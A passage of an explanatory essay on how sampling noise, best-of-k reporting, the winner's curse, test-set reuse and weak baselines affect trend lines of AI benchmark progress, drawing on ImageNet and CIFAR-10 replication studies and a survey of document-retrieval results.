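# Does noise in single comparisons distort long-run measurements of AI progress?

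## How noise and selective reporting act on a trend line

Researchers measure AI progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, so that anyone can test a system and get a score. Plotting the scores of many systems against their release dates gives a trend line. Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability start from the slope of this line, as do many arguments about investment and regulation.

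Every score on the trend line is an estimate. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, a model may answer the same question differently on a second try, and developers usually choose which of their results to publish. Many claims that one system beats another rest on gaps of about one point, which chance could easily produce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the usual practice as printing the highest number in bold, without necessarily testing whether the lead is statistically significant.

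People who accept all of this still disagree about how it affects the trend. Some argue that random errors fall on both sides of the truth, so a line through many points is roughly right even if the order of any two neighbouring points is unreliable. They often cite image recognition, where researchers built new versions of popular test sets and found that models kept nearly the same order. Others reply that published scores are not a random sample of the scores people obtained. A company may test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score, and an author may report only the run that came out well. Both practices favour scores that were high partly by luck, so averaging many of them does not remove the upward bias.

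Both arguments are statistically correct. Which one matters more for a given chart depends on how large the noise is, how heavily people selected among their results, and above all whether the noise or the selection changed over the years the chart covers.

### The error in one score

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions, most of which nobody will ever write. The quantity of interest is the share p that a model would get right across the whole pool. The test gives only the share it got right on n of them. If the questions are independent, that score has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of

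√(p(1 − p)/n)

Sampling noise is chance variation in a score that arises because a test has a limited number of questions. HumanEval, a widely used test of Python programming, has 164 problems, so the standard error for a model that solves half of them is √(0.5 × 0.5/164), or about 4 percentage points. With 500 questions, it would be 2.2 points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number.

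The formula can understate the standard error when questions are related. Reading tests often have several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to miss more than one of them. On DROP, one such test, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for this grouping, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

Seed noise comes instead from the starting value, called a seed, that a computer uses to generate randomness. Two training runs that differ only in the seed produce slightly different models, and two test runs of one finished model can also produce different answers. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test results, two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the reported gap between two different models. When a model answers each question once, the formula above accounts for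 random variation in its answers but not for variation between training runs.

Some of the error in a score comes from the test rather than the model. If the questions happen to be easy, every model scores a little too high, and the excess largely disappears when one score is subtracted from another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams, where a 10-point lead means more when both candidates took the same exam than when one took last year's. On HumanEval, Wang found that two models scoring near 50% need a gap of about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant by the conventional standard if an analyst treats their scores as unrelated. Comparing them question by question reduces this to about 8 points. Also averaging many answers to each question, which removes most of the luck in the answers, reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

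An error that all the models share changes the level of a trend line (how high it lies) but mostly not its slope (how fast it rises). The slope can still change somewhat, because an easy set of questions cannot raise a score of 95% as much as a score of 50%. And once the chart switches to another test, the models before and after the switch no longer share the same error, because the new questions may happen to be easier or harder.

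### Why the slope survives noise

Suppose twenty models appear at even intervals over four years. True quality rises by 5 points a year, and each score has an independent random error of 2 points. Neighbouring models then differ by about 1.05 points in true quality, but the difference between their scores has an error of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. The later, better model therefore scores below its predecessor about 35% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were pure chance.

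The slope is in much better shape. For a straight line fitted by least squares its standard error is

σ/√(Σ(t − t̄)²)

where σ is the error in one score, t is each model's date in years and t̄ is the average date. Here the sum comes to 29.5, and the standard error to 2/5.43, about 0.37 points a year. The fitted line would usually show a rise of between 4.3 and 5.7 points a year.

The precision of the trend line depends on the number of models and, even more, on the length of time they cover. A line fitted to the same twenty models within a single year would have an error of about 1.5 points a year. Comparing only the first and last models over the full four years would give a smaller error, 0.7 points a year, despite leaving out the other eighteen.

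This is the case for the relaxed view. It is hard to fault for pure noise, but it holds only if the errors centre on zero.

### What happens when people report the best of several tries

Errors in single comparisons stop centring on zero once somebody selects the best results. A result chosen for being the best tends to overstate its true value, an effect called the winner's curse. The idea is an old one in the study of auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) generalised it statistically to any decision in which someone estimates the value of several options and takes the highest. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an error of one standard deviation. The highest of the three estimates then averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero,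 although each estimate is unbiased. *Winner's Curse?* (Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, 2018) brought the phrase into a debate about the pace and rigour of machine learning.

The simplest form of the problem in AI is best-of-k reporting, which presents the highest of k attempts as if it were the only one. If the attempts are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution, the expected overstatement depends only on k and the noise σ. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the exact values. The last column shows the expected overstatement when σ is 2 points.

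| Attempts (k) | Expected overstatement | With σ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 5.0 |

The σ in this table covers only the noise that differs between attempts. Ten runs on the same questions share any error from the choice of questions, so a developer who picks the best run gains mostly from seed noise.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect on 2,047 spreadsheet-style datasets. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised the score by an average of 0.045, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and raised it on 92% of the datasets. The gain had disappeared on datasets of 5,000 rows, because too little noise was left to exploit. Roth leaves open how well these figures apply to text and images.

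If every developer in the twenty-model example reports the best of ten runs, every score rises by the same 3.1 points, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. Selection inflates the slope only if it gets stronger over time. If developers ran each model once at the start of the period and ten times by the end, the first score would be unbiased and the last would be 3.1 points too high. The trend would then overstate the true gain of 5 points a year by about 0.8 points a year.

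That is only about twice the slope's standard error, so it would be easy to miss with twenty models. With 2,000 models over the same four years, the standard error falls to 0.04 points a year, but the false 0.8 remains. The best of ten runs also varies about 40% less from one set of ten to the next than a single run does, so a chart of heavily selected scores looks less noisy.

The overstatement from reporting only the best attempt grows slowly as attempts increase, which weakens the case that selective reporting distorts long-run trends. Going from one attempt to ten adds 1.54σ, and going from ten to a hundred adds only 0.97σ. Selective reporting can keep tilting a trend at the same rate only if the number of attempts keeps multiplying.

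Real differences between the candidates also shrink the effect. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that, with three options, the overstatement falls from 0.85 standard deviations when they are equally good to 0.54 when their true values lie one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they lie three apart. A simulation error in the original paper had put the middle figure at 0.22, which made the curse seem to fade much faster than it does. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern with two models on a 500-question test. When the true gap is half a point, the worse model wins 43% of the time and the winning score is about 1.2 points too high. When the gap is 10 points, the winning score is less than a hundredth of a point too high.

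### Records

Many charts of AI progress show only a frontier line, which is a trend drawn through results that set a new record when they appeared. Lucky results are more likely to end up on this line, even if every developer honestly reports a single run.

Noise can make a trend line rise even in a field with no progress. If 100 equally good models are tested one after another, with 2 points of noise in each score, the first will score its true value on average, but the record will be about 5 points higher by the hundredth. About five of the results will have set a record when they came out, and a line through those five slopes upward. About 3 of the 5 points come in the first ten results, so a frontier line produced by noise alone tends to rise quickly and then flatten.

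Real progress limits the distortion because better models soon beat an old lucky score. In the twenty-model example, the record settles roughly 1 point above the newest model's true quality and stays about that far ahead. After the first few models, the trend line is therefore too high, but its slope is about right. The line becomes too steep again if a growing number of models of similar quality compete for each record, because this widens the gap.

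Selective reporting can also make the trend too flat if the noise shrinks over time, because early scores are then inflated more than late ones. This can happen even if nobody improves the test, since sampling variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks as scores approach 100%. On a 500-question test, the standard error is 2.2 points for a model at 50% and 1.3 points for a model at 90%. If selection could act on all of that error, best-of-ten reporting would inflate the first score by 3.4 points and the second by 2.1. If the two scores were four years apart, the measured trend would be too low by about a third of a point a year.

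SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks from public code repositories, gives a sense of how large these effects are in practice. Xu and colleagues repeatedly resampled its tasks, ranked all 173 entries on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full test. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of the top score of 79.2%. The record rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

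Each step runs from one record to the next, so the 13 steps add up to the last record minus the first. The luck in the records between them cancels, so we can't conclude that half of the year's progress was luck. By this estimate, the year's total rise is too large by at most 0.9 points on average, and by less if the record at the start of the year was also lucky. The estimate covers only luck from the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues worked from answers that developers had already submitted, so luck from rerunning the models, or from submitting only the best run, would add to this error.

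### Adding up the gains that papers report

The cancellation fails when researchers measure a new baseline for each paper. Suppose ten successive papers each improve a method by a true half point, and seed noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. For each paper, the researchers run the new method twice and report the better result, but run the previous paper's method only once for comparison. On average, each reported gain then includes 0.56 points of luck, and the ten gains add up to 10.6 points, more than double the true total of 5.

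The luck accumulates because each author reruns the previous method. On average, the rerun gives that method's true score, so the lucky excess drops out of the new baseline but stays in last year's claimed gain, and nobody subtracts it. If each author had instead copied the previous paper's published score, the claimed gains would have summed to the last score minus the first, and only the final excess of 0.56 would have remained. The safest check is to run the original method and its tenth successor side by side, once each. The expected difference is then 5 points, with a chance error of 1.4 in either direction and no bias.

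Selective reporting, or publishing the better results and leaving out the rest, happens across papers as well as within them. If researchers publish a new method whenever it beats the old one by any margin, a change that does nothing will be published half the time, and such published changes will show an average measured gain of 0.8 standard errors.

A stricter threshold lets through fewer results with no real effect, but it makes the small true effects that pass look larger. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, calculate this exaggeration for studies that report only statistically significant effects. Their exaggeration ratio is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. It depends on the study's power, which is the probability of finding a significant result for an effect of a given size. At 80% power, which requires a true effect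 of 2.8 standard errors, the ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. When the true effect equals one standard error, power is 17%, and by their method significant estimates average about two and a half times the true effect.

Their example is a survey in which the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more daughters than other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on sex ratios suggests that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if the real difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from a survey of that size would overstate it about eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign nearly one time in five.

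Small tests put AI research in a similar position. Wang puts the standard error of a question-by-question comparison on HumanEval at about 4 points. A true gain of 1 point is therefore statistically significant only if it is measured as a gain of nearly 8.

These calculations need a guess at the true effect, and Gelman and Carlin say that finding a reasonable one is the largest challenge. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman has since described the calculations as mainly rhetorical and not something he would use in practice. That is a fair reason to distrust any exact correction factor for a published gain, but the direction of the error does not depend on the guess.

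### Problems that are not noise

Three other problems are often confused with noise and selection but need different remedies. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a benchmark score as the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias and a random error. More questions and more runs shrink the random error but not the systematic bias.

Test-set reuse means repeatedly tuning models against the same test questions, which can fit the models to quirks of those questions. It resembles best-of-k, but each attempt builds on what the last one revealed, so the overstatement can grow faster than the table above suggests. Rerunning the finished model on the same questions will not expose the overstatement, but researchers can detect at least part of it by collecting new questions with the original procedure and testing the old models on them. Lower scores on the new questions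 are ambiguous, because those questions may be harder. If the models that gained most on the old test also gain on the new one, reuse cannot explain much of the trend.

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) also worry about reuse, but their main evidence concerns the choice of tasks. They scored about 55 language models on different combinations of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. Six different models came first across the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Repeating the tests would not settle which of the six is best, because the sets measure different things.

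A weak baseline is an older method run with less care than the new one, which makes the new one look better. *Show Your Work* (2019) notes that more intensive tuning alone can sometimes produce an improvement. When reported gains are added up, each paper with a weak baseline contributes a false gain. On a chart of absolute scores, weak baselines make the early points too low and the slope too steep. Rerunning the old method with the same lack of care reproduces the low score, so correcting it requires tuning the old method properly.

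Contamination is the appearance of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model gets the leaked questions right every time, so its inflated score can look stable. Like selection, contamination changes a trend's slope only if it changes over time. This is likely, because a published test has longer to spread across the web before later models train on it. Roth also found in the spreadsheet data that when copies of test rows leaked into the training data, algorithms with more capacity to memorise single examples benefited more. If the same holds for language models, even equal exposure to a leaked test would steepen the trend, because newer and larger models would gain more from it.

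## ImageNet and CIFAR-10: test sets built a second time

Most of the evidence for the relaxed view of noisy benchmarks comes from image recognition. During the 2010s, researchers in that field measured progress on two collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10, released in 2009, has tiny images, 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as frog, ship and truck. Its test set has 10,000 images. ImageNet has full-sized photographs in 1,000 categories, and most papers report accuracy on the same 50,000 photographs, known as the validation set. Accuracy usually means the share of images for which a model's first guess is correct.

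Researchers put these test images online and tuned one model after another against them for most of a decade, although a test set is supposed to stay unused until a model is finished. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results. So much reuse could have made progress look faster than it was, because the newest models had the most earlier tuning to build on.

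Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for this by building both test sets again.

### How they rebuilt the tests

The creators of CIFAR-10 picked their images from a much larger collection, Tiny Images, which has 80 million pictures sorted under about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword, then looked for unused images in the same keyword proportions. For example, "stealth bomber" is the most common keyword for aeroplanes in both the original and the new set. One author selected candidates by following the original instructions to student labellers, and a second author removed unclear ones, which left 2,000 new images.

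ImageNet took more work. The original validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, so the team downloaded 208,145 candidates from Flickr, mostly from the year after the original collection ended. At least ten paid online workers marked whether each candidate showed the right object. The share who said yes is the image's selection frequency. The team mixed some original validation images into the same tasks to get their selection frequencies too. For each category, the team drew ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals, which made 10,000 in all.

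They completed both new test sets before running any models on the images. They then tested 34 CIFAR-10 models and 67 ImageNet models, ranging from methods older than deep learning to the best models of 2018.

### Lower scores, but no smaller gains

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling noise is too small to explain this, since a score on 10,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of at most about 1 point either way.

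The effect on a trend line depends on how the drop in accuracy varies between models. Suppose a field truly gained 20 points while its published scores rose by 26, with the other 6 coming from models that had fitted the test. On new images, the gain would be only 20 points, and a plot of new accuracy against old would have a slope of 20/26, or about 0.77. A slope below 1 is therefore a sign that reusing the test set exaggerated progress.

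Recht and colleagues found that each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test went with 1.69 extra points on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76). For ImageNet, the figure was 1.11 (1.07 to 1.19). AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, scored 26.4 points below the best model on the old ImageNet images and 28.2 points below it on the new ones. Later models had more opportunity to benefit from reuse of the old test sets, yet their accuracy fell less on the new ones.

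This is better evidence about the trend than the preserved ranking of the models, which people quote more often, because a test could rank every model correctly and still show every gain at twice its true size.

The slope of 1.69 looks like more than it is, though. A model that already scores 98% has almost no room to improve, so a harder test will spread the best models further apart even if nothing else has changed. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of this. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier's accuracy on a test is

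Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where μ is the average difficulty of the images, σ is how much the difficulty varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies undoes the squeeze near 100%. If the new test is harder but equally varied, every classifier then falls by the same amount and the slope is exactly 1.

The CIFAR-10 scores fit this well. The best model lost 2.9 points and the worst lost 15.4, but on the adjusted scale their losses are 0.45 and 0.50. The slope between the two models is therefore about 1.04 on the adjusted scale, compared with 1.69 in raw points. For ImageNet, the adjusted slope from AlexNet to the best model is about 0.94. A slope slightly below 1 could reflect a little reuse of the original test set, or new photographs that vary more in difficulty. In either case, nearly all of the measured progress carried over to the new images,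 though whether it grew depends on the choice of scale.

### Neighbours changed places

The order of the models changed little overall. None of the 34 CIFAR-10 models moved more than four places, and the five weakest kept their ranks. This table shows nine of the 34, with accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
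| Shake-Shake 32d | 96.6 | 89.8 | 11 | 13 |
| DARC | 96.6 | 89.5 | 12 | 16 |
| ResNeXt 4x64d | 96.4 | 89.6 | 13 | 15 |
| PyramidNet 110-270 | 96.3 | 90.5 | 14 | 11 |
| ResNeXt 8x64d | 96.2 | 90.0 | 15 | 12 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Random features 32k | 83.3 | 67.9 | 34 | 34 |

The six models in the middle of the table scored within 0.7 points of each other on the old test. On the new test they still filled places 11 to 16, but nine of the 15 pairs among them switched order, so the old scores predicted their order about as well as chance.

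Of the 561 possible pairs among the 34 models, 25 (under 5%) changed order. Of the 33 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, nine (27%) changed order. No two models more than 0.8 points apart on the old test swapped places. The high agreement in the full ranking therefore comes mostly from comparisons that nobody doubted, such as a 2018 network against a method from before deep learning.

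The same thing happened among the top ImageNet models, where it matters most for claims of a record. The four best models originally scored between 82.5% and 82.9%. On the new images, their scores were within 0.1 points of each other, with the original leader in third place and the model that had been fourth in first.

A swap in rank between the two tests does not prove that the old order was wrong. The new CIFAR-10 test has only 2,000 images, so a score near 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, roughly three times that of the old test. Neither test can reliably separate two models that differ by a few tenths of a point.

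### Why the new photographs were harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that the large drop on ImageNet came from the choice of images. They built two other versions of the new test from the same candidates, using images that more workers had approved. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main version than on the original ImageNet, but 2.1 points higher on the version with the most widely approved images. All three versions consisted of correctly labelled images from the same website.

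This was puzzling because the main version was supposed to match the original in this respect. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that noise in the selection frequencies explained much of the puzzle. With about ten workers per image, some mediocre pictures get high approval by luck. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their collection for quality, while the new candidates came straight from Flickr and included many more poor pictures. A Flickr picture with 75% approval was therefore more likely to have reached that figure partly by luck than an ImageNet picture with the same approval.

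They compare it to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins rigged to always land heads. If every coin is tossed ten times, a few of the fair ones will also land heads all ten times, and they will look identical to the rigged coins until someone tosses them again. This is the winner's curse, here affecting the choice of images.

Engstrom and colleagues measured selection frequencies again by showing both sets of images to 40 new workers. Recht's team had measured an average of 71% for the old images and 73% for the new. The repeat measurements were 85.2% for the old and 80.7% for the new, so the new images were in fact less recognisable. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the original matching with only five workers per image, which makes the measurements noisier, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

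After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The slope fell from 1.13 in their data to 1.01 ± 0.09.

The correction removes the evidence that gains were larger on new images, but it also makes the main conclusion easier to trust. The corrected comparison uses two tests of similar difficulty, so the squeezed scale is mostly no longer a problem, and the slope is still about 1. The margin of error includes slopes as low as 0.92, in which case reusing the original test set could have exaggerated the gains by about 2 of the 26 points between AlexNet and the best model of 2018.

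Test set reuse could also account for some of the remaining 3.6 points. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out reuse that inflated every model's score by the same amount. That would raise the whole ImageNet trend without changing its slope. To detect it, they would need unused images from the original draw, but nobody had kept any for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

### Tests with data from the same draw

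The creators of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s, prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, possibly because computers of the time struggled with more. The other 50,000 were later lost. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed them from the archive that had supplied the originals and tested well-known methods on them. Nobody could have tuned a model on these digits in the intervening 25 years. Error rates differed slightly from those on the familiar 10,000, but the methods ranked in broadly the same order.

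Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, provides many more examples. During a contest, entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The final ranking uses separate data that the organisers score only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is reassuring about repeated submission in general, but the contests are a less demanding test than ImageNet. They end after a few months, and entrants know that a hidden test will decide who wins, whereas researchers publishing ImageNet results faced no hidden test.

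Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, tested for overfitting without collecting new data. They made slightly altered copies of the original test images, weighted them so that a model not tuned to the test set should have the same error rate on the copies as on the originals, and checked whether the error rates differed. They found no sign that ImageNet models had overfitted the test set.

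### Why reuse did so little damage

Large test sets are part of the answer. At 80% accuracy, a score on 50,000 images has a standard error of 0.18 points. Picking the best of 100 equally good models with unrelated errors would inflate the top score by about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.45 points. Tuning in which each attempt builds on the last can inflate scores more, but it also starts from very little noise.

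In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues add another reason: image classifiers are highly similar, so more of the sampling noise cancels when researchers compare two of them. Only images that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong can affect the difference in their scores. If those make up a share d of n test images, the standard error of the difference is at most √(d/n). For ImageNet and a d of 15%, that limit is 0.17 points, compared with 0.25 for two models at 80% accuracy whose errors are unrelated. Because the models are similar, 100 attempts also give fewer than 100 separate chances of a lucky score.

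A new model can be similar to an older one and still be more accurate. Mania and colleagues point out that two models that are 85% similar can differ in accuracy by up to 15 points, if the same model is right every time they disagree. For comparison, they put the whole improvement since AlexNet at about 17 points on an easier measure, which counts a model as correct if the right answer is among its five best guesses.

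Recht and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, which is that researchers mostly build on a new method only when it clearly beats the old one, so many small differences in test results never influence later work. An algorithm called the Ladder uses a similar principle to protect contests from overfitting. The CIFAR-10 models shared many errors, which fits the similarity explanation, but Recht and colleagues say their experiments offer little evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

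These protections are weaker for a small test. At equal accuracy, the 164 problems of HumanEval, a programming test, give about 17 times as much sampling noise as ImageNet's 50,000 images. The safe reuse of ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to how much a test as small as HumanEval can safely be reused.

### Lucky training runs

Recht and colleagues tested finished models on the rebuilt test sets, downloading trained networks where they could and otherwise running the published training code. If the original researchers had trained ten networks and released only the best, the new results would also leave out the other nine.

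The new test would expose this if the tenth network just happened to get a few more of the original test images right. But the network might really be better, in which case it should also do well on new images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, addressed this question by training the same networks many times with different seeds.

Jordan found that the spread of scores is close to what one would expect if each run made its errors independently, image by image. Some images are easy and every run gets them right. Others are close calls that go either way from run to run. If pᵢ is the share of runs that classify image i correctly, the standard deviation of the test score is

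√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/n

Suppose that a model has an independent 50% chance of correctly classifying each of 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and that its results on the rest never vary. The standard deviation of its accuracy across runs is then √250/10,000, or 0.16 percentage points. A run two standard deviations above average has classified about 32 more images correctly by chance. That gives it no advantage on new images, because the uncertain ones are different.

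In Jordan's experiments, standard training runs with different random seeds varied noticeably in accuracy on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, but very little in estimated accuracy on the wider population of images. Most of the gain from a lucky seed therefore does not carry over to other images from that population.

In principle, a rebuilt test removes the benefit of picking the best seed, but that benefit is too small to detect on the new CIFAR-10 test. With the toss-up figures above, picking the best of ten runs adds about 0.25 points, while a single score on the new test has a standard error of 0.7. Averaging over 34 models does not solve this, because the new images were also several points harder, and a 0.25-point drop cannot be separated from that effect. Still, an error of 0.25 points could hardly have affected the trend, since accuracy on the old test rose by 9.9 points from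 cuda-convnet, an early deep network, to the best model.

Jordan's result applies to training that works reliably. Some methods fail outright on some seeds, and an author who releases one good network hides those failures. Testing that network on new images measures how good it is, but not how often someone else would get one like it.

A new test also cannot correct a weak baseline. Recht and colleagues had to write their own code for Fisher vectors, a method from before deep learning. Their version scored 17 points below the published figure on the five-guess measure, and they warn readers not to treat it as an exact reproduction. If they had used that score as the starting point of a trend, the gain from deep learning would have looked considerably larger than it was.

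### Training the old designs again

Later work by Hardt and others addresses some of these gaps by retraining. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, object that the new ImageNet test shared too much with the old one, including the website, the categories, the labelling procedure and the trained networks. Any of these might explain why the order held. So they built a dataset with as little in common with ImageNet as possible except its size. It has 1,000 new categories with 1,000 images each. They chose the images by matching captions from a huge web crawl. No human checked the labels, and many are wrong.

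They then trained nine well-known designs on it from scratch, from AlexNet to networks of the early 2020s. AlexNet got the same tuning budget as its successors, which removes one common source of weak baselines. They also fixed the rules in advance so that they could not keep adjusting a model until it gave the result they expected.

All nine models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt also divided each model's accuracy by AlexNet's and compared these ratios across the two datasets, finding a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

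That slope depends on the unit. The best model scored about one and a half times AlexNet's accuracy on both datasets, rising from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from roughly 40% to 60% on ImageNot. In percentage points, the gain on ImageNot was about 30% smaller. Wrong labels probably hold down the top scores, so the lower figure isn't necessarily fairer, and Salaudeen and Hardt warn against reading their slope in the same way as Recht's. Their experiment is strong evidence that the designs improved in the order people believed, but weaker evidence of how fast they improved.

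When the same designs were trained three times each on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped, which leaves their order uncertain. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a review of evidence on whether benchmarks measure what they should, similarly concludes that rankings are largely consistent across variants of ImageNet and ways of scoring it, but that finer comparisons are more sensitive to the choice of score.

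### Real gains with a limited reach

Even when a gain holds up on new images of the same kind, it may not carry over to other tasks. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt adapted models with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% to six practical tasks, such as identifying animals in camera-trap pictures and classifying satellite images. On several tasks, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. On some, training on altered copies of the images helped even when a newer model design did not.

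Mistakes in the labels also became a problem towards the end of ImageNet's useful life. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a new set of labels for the validation images, based on fresh human judgements. Among the weaker half of the models, scores on the old and new labels rose together in a nearly straight line. This relationship was weaker among the strongest models, and several models already matched the new labels better than the original labels did. At that point a model could raise its score on the old labels by learning their mistakes. Recht's slope might not reveal this, because a second test set collected and labelled by the same procedure can repeat the same kinds of mistake.

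Hardt has since developed the reassuring argument most fully in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), a Princeton University Press book, and in the essay mentioned earlier. In the essay, Hardt concedes that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even between similar ones. The ranking of models does carry over, and Hardt regards it as the main scientific product of a benchmark. This is a sound defence of using benchmarks to choose between methods, but a weaker defence of trend lines, because they are drawn through the accuracy figures.

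Hardt also does not extend the argument to language models. ImageNet models mostly trained on the same images, whereas language models train on different and often undisclosed collections of web text, so one model may have trained on more material relevant to a test than another. Many language benchmarks also combine scores from many tasks into one ranking, and Hardt notes that adding weak models to some of these benchmarks can change the order of the top models. To correct for differences in training data, Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific material before testing it. Other researchers have stayed closer to Recht's approach by writing new versions of existing questions, most often in mathematics.

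## Document retrieval and metric learning: reported gains that did not add up

The gains on ImageNet held up when researchers tested old models on new photographs. But in document retrieval and metric learning, other researchers went back over years of reported improvements and found little overall progress. Document retrieval is the study of how a search engine should rank documents for a query. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a program can find matches for a picture. These findings are the strongest historical evidence for the worry that AI trend lines are misleading, although luck in single comparisons explains only a small part of the gap between reported and actual progress.

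### Ten years of search results

Retrieval researchers test systems on shared collections of documents and queries, with human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Many of these collections come from TREC, a yearly evaluation in which teams submit rankings for new queries without knowing the right answers. The usual measure is average precision. To compute it for one query, researchers go to each relevant document in the ranked list, calculate the share of results down to that point that are relevant, and average those shares, counting zero for any relevant document the system missed. The system's score is the mean over all queries and lies between 0 and 1.

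Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, collected the scores reported on TREC collections in papers at two leading conferences, SIGIR (1998 to 2008) and CIKM (2004 to 2008). They recorded the baseline's score and the improved system's score for each paper. The survey covered 108 papers, according to *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a shorter account by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues.

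Retrieval scores did not rise between 1998 and 2008, although many papers reported statistically significant improvements. Papers from 2008 had about the same baseline and final scores as papers from 1998. Many of the 2008 results were below the median TREC entry of ten years earlier. Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, scored 0.248 on one of the collections, higher than all but four of the results published since its release.

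Only three papers reported any score above the best automatic entry in the original evaluation. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is a little unfair, because the best of a large pool of entries probably benefited from luck. But this winner's curse can't explain results below the median, and later researchers also had the advantage of knowing the right answers. The survey was able to detect progress, since it showed that scores kept improving on one TREC task from 2003, which involved finding good starting pages on the web for a topic.

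The false trend in retrieval therefore existed only in the claimed gains. Anyone who added up those gains would have seen a decade of rapid progress, but a line through the scores was flat. A table of the published scores was enough to show this without new experiments. Nobody had made one before, perhaps because the 108 papers used 83 different variants of the test collections, which made their results hard to compare.

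The flat line overstates the stagnation. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, point out that the charts mixed short queries of a few words with long ones that describe in detail what the user wants. The best TREC scores commonly came from long queries, so a new method tested on short ones had little chance of beating them. When Kharazmi and colleagues redrew the main charts for short queries only, at least two results on every collection beat the best TREC score, and on two collections most results did. Retrieval improved somewhat during the decade, but by far less than the sum of the claimed gains.

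### Why the gains did not accumulate

Armstrong and colleagues blamed weak baselines. A researcher would add a new technique to a mediocre search engine, measure a real improvement, and publish it. The next researcher would start from another mediocre search engine instead of the improved one.

This would do little harm if techniques were additive, meaning that each gave the same gain whatever it was added to. Combining ten techniques would then produce all ten gains. But two techniques often use the same clue. If a search engine already finds documents that use a synonym of the query word, a second way of finding them adds nothing.

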